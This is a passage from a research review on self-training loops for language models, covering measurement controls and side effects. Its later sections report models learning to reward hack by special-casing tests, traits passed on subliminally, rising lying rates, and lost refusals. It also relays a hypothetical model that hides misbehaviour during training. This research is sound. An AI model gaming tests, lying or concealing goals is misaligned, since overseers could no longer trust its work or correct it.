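These experiments mostly used online reinforcement learning. Strozzi asked the same question about STaR, on a task where checking takes almost no compute and is never wrong. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as a name and its reformatted version, and must write a short program that applies it to other inputs. An interpreter runs the program and checks that the output exactly matches the expected text.

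The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B already trained on such programs. In each of two rounds, it wrote programs for new tasks and trained on the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of 200 tasks solved at least once, for one training run.

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
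| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts every time, on both sets of tasks. The gain at eight attempts also shrank from one round to the next. Yet the training data became more varied, with the average number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. Evidently, the variety of the data a loop collects does not reliably predict the variety of the resulting model's outputs.

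Strozzi does not claim that self-training can never add ability. The experiment lasted two rounds and did not encourage the model to try unusual programs. The results also cast doubt on claims based on problems that a model "never" solves. Some task categories had a success rate of zero in the first test because they contained only three to five tasks. In larger samples from these categories, the starting model solved between 5% and 38% of the tasks.

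### Testing a copy that never trained

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how large such false gains can be. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each with 256 new problems, and drew 128 samples per test problem before training and after each round. They also ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the model, so any problem this copy appeared to gain or lose was a measurement error.

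With one greedy answer per problem, the frozen copy appeared to learn six of 200 MATH-500 problems and forget nine. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but servers process requests in batches, and small numerical differences between batches can change a token. In a direct test, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to four when the team sent requests one at a time.

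Taking more samples did not resolve the issue. A common measure counts a problem as newly solved if the original model never solved it and the trained model solved it at least once. On 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, the frozen copy solved none of 25 problems in its first 128 attempts, then solved seven of them in its next 128, each exactly once.

For example, a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time. It then has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. So nearly half of such problems that the first test missed would count as newly solved.

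Requiring two correct samples removes all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with each other, in 110 ordered pairs, the stricter rule still counted an average of 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly solved. In one run, the self-trained model scored no higher than that, with one problem out of 21 (4.8%).

### A better test for new ability

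Xu's team then combined the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 samples per problem. They used Fisher's exact test on each problem to check whether the trained model's 128 samples contained more correct answers than expected from the baseline, correcting for the number of problems tested. If training changed nothing and only one of the 1,536 samples for a problem was correct, the chance of it falling among the new samples would be 128/1,536, or 8.3%, so a single success is not enough to count. If two were correct, the chance of both falling among the new samples would be 0.7%, so two successes can be enough.

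The audit compared four kinds of training. Three fine-tuned the model on rationales: its own, chosen by majority vote; its own, chosen by an answer key, as in STaR; and correct ones written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The fourth was reinforcement learning with the majority reward. The table shows how many AIME problems improved, grouped by how often the model solved them in 1,408 attempts before this training. Ranges cover three runs.

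| | Change in accuracy (points) | 10 problems, never solved | 12 problems, solved 1 to 5 times | 38 problems, solved more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 17 |
| Answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Stronger model's rationales | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 7 | 25 to 26 |
| Majority reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Frozen copy | not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

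In each run, training on the stronger model's rationales improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved accuracy on 0 to 2. All the fine-tuning runs drew on the same problems and kept similar amounts of data. The stronger model's rationales also raised overall accuracy far more, but in a regression that adjusted for this overall gain, they still raised the odds of a correct answer on these 22 problems by a further factor of almost seven. Training on majority answers had no clear extra effect on these problems.

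This is good evidence that self-training did little for rarely solved problems, but weaker evidence about problems the model could not solve at all. Of the ten problems with no correct sample, the stronger model's rationales improved five in at least one run, and all the self-training runs together improved two. That difference could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues write that no self-trained model gave more than one correct sample on any of these ten, which conflicts with the two improvements in the table, because one correct sample would not have been enough to pass the test.

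The experiment was also short, with about 270 training steps on a small set of added parameters. Longer self-training might reach more problems, but it also has risks. Training with the majority reward on the AIME problems ended in endless repetition in all three runs, and the table shows the only one that lasted three rounds. In another run, the votes were more accurate in the second round (85.1%) than in the first (77.9%), but after the second round, 96% of the model's test answers ran past the length limit.

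### Problems that models solve less often afterwards

To measure damage, Xu and colleagues selected 1,163 MATH problems that the model could already solve, but not every time. Its accuracy on them averaged about 55%. They counted a problem as damaged if at least half of the model's samples were correct at the start and fewer than about 41% were correct later.

Training on rationales chosen by an answer key made the model worse on 106 problems, and training on majority answers made it worse on 88. The frozen copy, tested the same number of times, typically appeared to get worse on eight. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the answer-key run, so these losses can't be seen from the average alone.

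In each run, solve rates on more than half of the damaged problems fell by over 23 percentage points, the largest change in any comparison of the frozen copy with itself. These are real losses of reliability, although the model could still occasionally solve many of the problems. Because the team chose problems with solve rates near 50% to make changes visible, the counts are a poor guide to how often self-training lowers solve rates in general.

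The balance between gains and losses varied from run to run. On a sample of 175 problems, answer-key filtering damaged between 0.45 and 0.74 problems for each one it improved, and accuracy rose in all three runs. With majority voting, the ratio was 0.55, 1.33 and 1.53 in the three runs, and accuracy rose only in the first. A single run could therefore have suggested either that majority voting helps or that it doesn't.

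There is no reliable count of the damage from training on the stronger model's rationales, because answers cut off by the length limit are scored as wrong. The model picked up its teacher's longer style, and the share of cut-off answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. A count would therefore have made the most effective kind of training look the most destructive.

Researchers had noticed similar losses before they had such controls. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) trained models repeatedly on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Repeated fine-tuning reduced the variety of solutions and worsened transfer to the algebra problems. Repeated preference learning improved transfer, but all the methods widened the gap between easier and harder problems. In programming, Lin found that none of the training methods produced gains that carried over from the training distribution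 to a separate set of hard problems or to problems in languages other than English.

### How close self-generated labels come to gold labels

Even if a loop adds no new ability, it might achieve as much as training with an answer key. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program generates the puzzles, each with one correct solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

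The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. It then trained by preference learning on pairs of solutions, one it had mostly judged correct and one it had mostly judged wrong. For the comparison, an answer key supplied the verdicts instead. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people, starting from 31.0%.

| Training puzzles | Model's own verdicts | Answer key |
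|---|---|---|
| Two or three people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Two or three people, then four or five | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues describe a gap of about 8 to 13 points, but they calculated that range by comparing every method with the best answer-key result. When the training puzzles were the same, the gap was 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two. The gap was similar on the hardest puzzles, which have six to eight people. Accuracy on those rose from 10.3% to 20.6% with the model's own verdicts and to 28.2% with an answer key.

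Gold labels in the last stage made up for their absence earlier. Training first on the model's own verdicts and then on gold labels also reached 53.3%, while the reverse order reached 48.0% at best. This suggests using a limited supply of gold labels on the harder problems.

The answer key made less difference for a larger model. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 51.1% using its own verdicts, and to 52.8% when it could also revise solutions it had judged wrong. One round with an answer key gave 53.6%. This comparison somewhat favors self-training, because the answer-key run apparently did not include revisions. Revision did not improve the 1B model.

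As in the other studies, pass@1 improved but pass@32 hardly changed. The gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 open-ended problems, Gemma 3 4B improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible errors on such problems.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Some of the apparent gains may have little to do with the information in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

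Random rewards don't push the model in any direction on average, so the push must have come from something else. Shao's team suggested clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one batch can change a token's probability. If the limit on increases is 20%, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit because it can rise by at most 11%. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. For this model, that includes reasoning written as computer code, which often works well.

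*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a related argument that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more.

Leaked test data is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. If a model saw a problem and its answer in pre-training, almost any further training might make it more likely to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested models on newly generated arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, only correct rewards gave stable gains on these problems.

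Leaks could also distort comparisons at large $k$, because an original model that occasionally recalls a memorized answer would appear able to solve the problem. This cannot explain the results of Strozzi or Qi's team, who generated their own problems, but it might affect results on older mathematics benchmarks.

Leaked data probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from soon after it had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Both versions then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. Depending on which version had written the responses, the earlier one gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points and the later one 4.5 or 13.7.

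The team also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and give a number. A still later version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Random tokens contain no problem to solve, so the model probably learned to follow the instruction more consistently.

These best runs overstate what random rewards can achieve. The 68.5% was the highest result of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires an answer key. The averages are much smaller and a fairer guide.

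To show that the votes taught the model something, self-training researchers therefore need to compare the majority reward with a random one on the same model, preferably using problems written after its pre-training ended. An untrained model alone is not a sufficient control.

### Which results hold on other models

Random rewards produce large gains on MATH-500 in only some models. But Mao and colleagues found that the instruction had the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so sensitivity to the instruction is not limited to OLMo 2 or the mathematics-trained Qwen models.

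The loss of coverage at large $k$ is more general, although its size varies. Yue and colleagues found it in Llama-3.1-8B as well as the Qwen models. Wu and colleagues examined eight trained models, and all of them lost more questions than they gained. A 1B OLMo 2 model gained 83 questions and lost 104, while a 14B Nemotron model gained eight and lost 23. The larger models had less to gain because they already solved most of the mathematics questions at the start.

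Most of those models trained with gold labels or another external check, so the results describe reinforcement learning in general more than training on a model's own votes. For closed loops, Qi and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose in both Gemma and Qwen models, though the gain depended heavily on model size and task. The comparison of self-training with training on a stronger model's rationales for rarely solved problems used only Qwen3-8B, as did Xu's damage counts. Repeating that audit on another model family would require at least nine evaluations of the untrained model, because with only four, the estimated rate of false gains varied too much to be useful.

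## Habits and errors that a filter on final answers does not remove

Self-training can change a model's habits even when every kept answer is correct. An answer key shows whether a solution to the coat problem ends in 39.60, but not whether the model considered cheating while solving it or will still refuse a dangerous request after training.

### What a filter selects by accident

Suppose a fraction $q$ of a model's rationales share some feature, such as leaving out a final check. Rationales with the feature pass the filter with probability $a$, and the others pass with probability $b$. Among the kept rationales, the feature's share $q'$ satisfies

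$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If rationales with and without a feature pass the filter equally often, the feature's share stays the same on average and drifts only by chance. If rationales with the feature pass slightly more often, the feature spreads, even if it is unwanted. With pass rates of 55% for rationales with a habit and 50% for those without it, a habit present in 10% of rationales would reach 22% after ten rounds of fresh samples, if nothing else changed. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also passes the filter.

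Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that when a reward omits part of what people want, it is usually possible to raise that reward while lowering the true reward. Their result doesn't predict whether this will happen in a particular training run.

A majority vote can also miss errors that training has introduced. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the model must write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The original model solved this problem in 104 of 128 attempts. After three rounds of fine-tuning on majority answers to other problems, it succeeded in only eight. In the response they print, the trained model correctly writes 11000111 but counts six ones instead of five, so it answers 3 instead of 2. Since 3 is now its most common answer, a vote would make 3 the pseudo-label.

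### Correct code from reasoning about cheating

In programming, reward hacking often means passing the tests without solving the problem, for example by writing an expected output into the code. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to reward hack from solutions that contain no reward hacking.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's request, told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the solution. The model did so 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on the resulting 146 examples, either with the system prompt left in or with it removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated less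 than before when trained with the prompt and more than before when trained without it.

The rationales suggest why. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the model writes that a test expects the wrong minimum of three numbers, discusses adding a special case, and then writes a correct function. With the system prompt removed, the training example shows a model reasoning about cheating unprompted.

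The team also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The team did not train on the code without the rationales, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

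The result is fairly reassuring for ordinary self-training, which uses the same prompt for sampling and training. It is less reassuring for STaR's hints, which the developers remove before training, because a habit of reasoning backwards from a known answer could then spread.

Developers can also teach good habits by changing the prompt. *ThinkSafe* (2026) adds a refusal instruction to harmful requests, then builds training data from the model's responses that a separate safety classifier accepts. In later work, Azarbal samples responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and reinforces them under prompts more tolerant of it.

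Training with an external check can change a model's honesty even without such a change of prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports tests on two models before and after reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the researchers had not made easy to cheat on. On one benchmark, both models cheated less after training. On another, one model's cheating rate stayed at 0.5% while the other's rose to 6.4%. On a separate honesty test, the rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in the first model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the second.

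### Traits carried by text that never mentions them

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers.
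2. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these lists without the system prompt.
4. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats more than it did before.

Cloud's team also found the effect when the training data was code or reasoning. Transmission required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly.

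Reading the lists would not reveal the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with randomly drawn ones that preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. With small Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

The number lists are an extreme case, but ordinary text can carry traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 nano on faithful paraphrases written by a copy of the model that had a particular trait. Of the five traits tested, two transferred strongly, two weakly and one not measurably, even though filters had removed any mention of them.

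A simplified calculation shows why a shared base model matters. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts change with its parameters, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is proportional to $J^\top J \delta$. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

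$$\delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. Cloud's team proved a related theorem. The argument doesn't hold for a student with a different base model from the teacher's, because its outputs depend on its parameters in a different way.

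In self-training, the teacher and student always share a base model. But if they are the same model with the same prompt, $\delta$ is zero and there is nothing new to transmit, just as the average update on unfiltered samples is zero. The result matters more for loops such as STaR and ReST-EM, which restart from the original model in every round. In these loops, $\delta$ is the change made by the previous round, including side effects, and training on the new text can bring that change back.

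Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested a chain of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it write number lists, filtered out any list that contained more than digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations in each of three chains. The first teachers mentioned owls in every response to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 responses. These rates may not be typical, because two of the three first teachers were chosen partly because most of their lists passed the filter.

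The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one.

This fragility makes traits easier to miss. With no system prompt, Vo's tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. When the team added these models' shifts to the original model, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of responses. Testers can also look for the wrong trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's preference sometimes changes a different preference in the student more than it changes the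 matching one.

### Whether traits grow over repeated rounds

The trait Vo's team studied faded, but it began at its maximum, so it could not have grown. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and misalignment, would grow. They trained a model to show a trait, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Unlike Vo's team, they did not filter out text that showed the trait. They counted a trait as amplified if its score, out of 100, rose by at least 15 points in the fourth round or later.

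| Training method | Model at the start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat responses | Original | Traits mostly faded or stayed level |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Original | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference learning | Latest | Frequent amplification |
| Preference learning | Original | Almost no amplification |

The rare cases in the first two rows were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

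Preference learning that continued from the latest model was more worrying, because traits could grow while the text stayed fairly coherent. In these runs, the preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so each update rewarded whatever distinguished the two. A filter based on correct answers doesn't automatically reward those differences, although it could favour a trait that happens to accompany correct answers. Roe's experiments don't include such a filter, so we can't tell from them how often that happens.

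### Refusing harmful requests

A loop that trains on mathematics or code may contain no harmful requests. Its filter then does not directly affect whether the model refuses them, but training can still change that behavior because it updates parameters that refusals also depend on.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shuai Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after several kinds of self-training. Four models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own programming tasks, all gave fewer safe responses afterwards on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. In repeat runs on two 7B models, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. After self-training, a computer-use agent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

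The results are consistent across several models, but their cause is less clear. Two of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which often follow instructions poorly. A confused response to a harmful request counts as safe, so better general ability could lower the safety score. That can't explain the computer-use agent's results, because the agent had explicitly refused such requests before. The before-and-after comparison doesn't show that self-generated data is worse than other data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that models also become less safe after training on harmless reasoning data in general.

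Repairing the damage may take little data. In the *Self-Jailbreaking* experiments, mixing in as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning kept the success rate of harmful requests low without reducing reasoning ability. Shuai Shao's team had less success with a short round of safety training after Absolute Zero. The safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain of 13 safe responses out of 400 that could be due to chance.

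Xu and colleagues show that a small test can easily produce a false alarm. They first measured refusals on ten prompts, and the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points after training on rationales chosen using an answer key. A reversal on one prompt is enough to cause that drop. They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four responses to each, and ran the test three times on the same saved models. The table shows the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

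| Rationales chosen by | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The fall of 11.5 points was statistically significant on its own, but neither of the other runs reproduced it. Since the models had not changed between runs, the differences came from sampling. The four responses to a prompt also tend to agree, so 200 responses give much less information than 200 separate prompts would. Xu and colleagues conclude that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, so there may have been a harmful effect or none.

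This means that a safety comparison needs repeated tests of the untrained model, just as an accuracy comparison does. It does not refute Shuai Shao's findings, because HarmBench has eight times as many prompts and Xu's training runs were short.

### Two arguments from 2022

In 2022, as researchers began training language models on their own outputs, an AI safety writer warned that this could amplify alignment failures already in the model. In the worst case, a model with its own goals would realize it was in training, hide its misbehaviour, and use its role as a critic to pass those goals on. The writer preferred methods in which models help people give feedback but people make the final judgement.

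A more optimistic commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Jiaxin Huang's paper argued that a system that improves by reasoning in human language should be easier to align than one that modifies itself in some less familiar way. One advantage is that people can read the training data.

Later evidence supports a weaker form of the warning. Unwanted habits can survive a filter, but in Roe's experiments they rarely grew unless preference learning continued from the latest model. None of these experiments tested the worst case, a model deliberately working against its training. Azarbal and colleagues observed cheating even though they had checked the final answers by hand, so a reviewer would have had to judge the reasoning too to prevent it.

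Readable reasoning helped in that experiment because the team could see how often the model was thinking about the tests. But when they read ten random examples, they judged seven to be innocent, two suspicious and one borderline, so a reviewer who read only a few could easily have missed the pattern. Reading does not help detect a preference carried by the frequencies of numbers, or a loss of refusals after training on harmless code. Finding those changes requires testing the trained model on requests outside the training data and with more than one system prompt.
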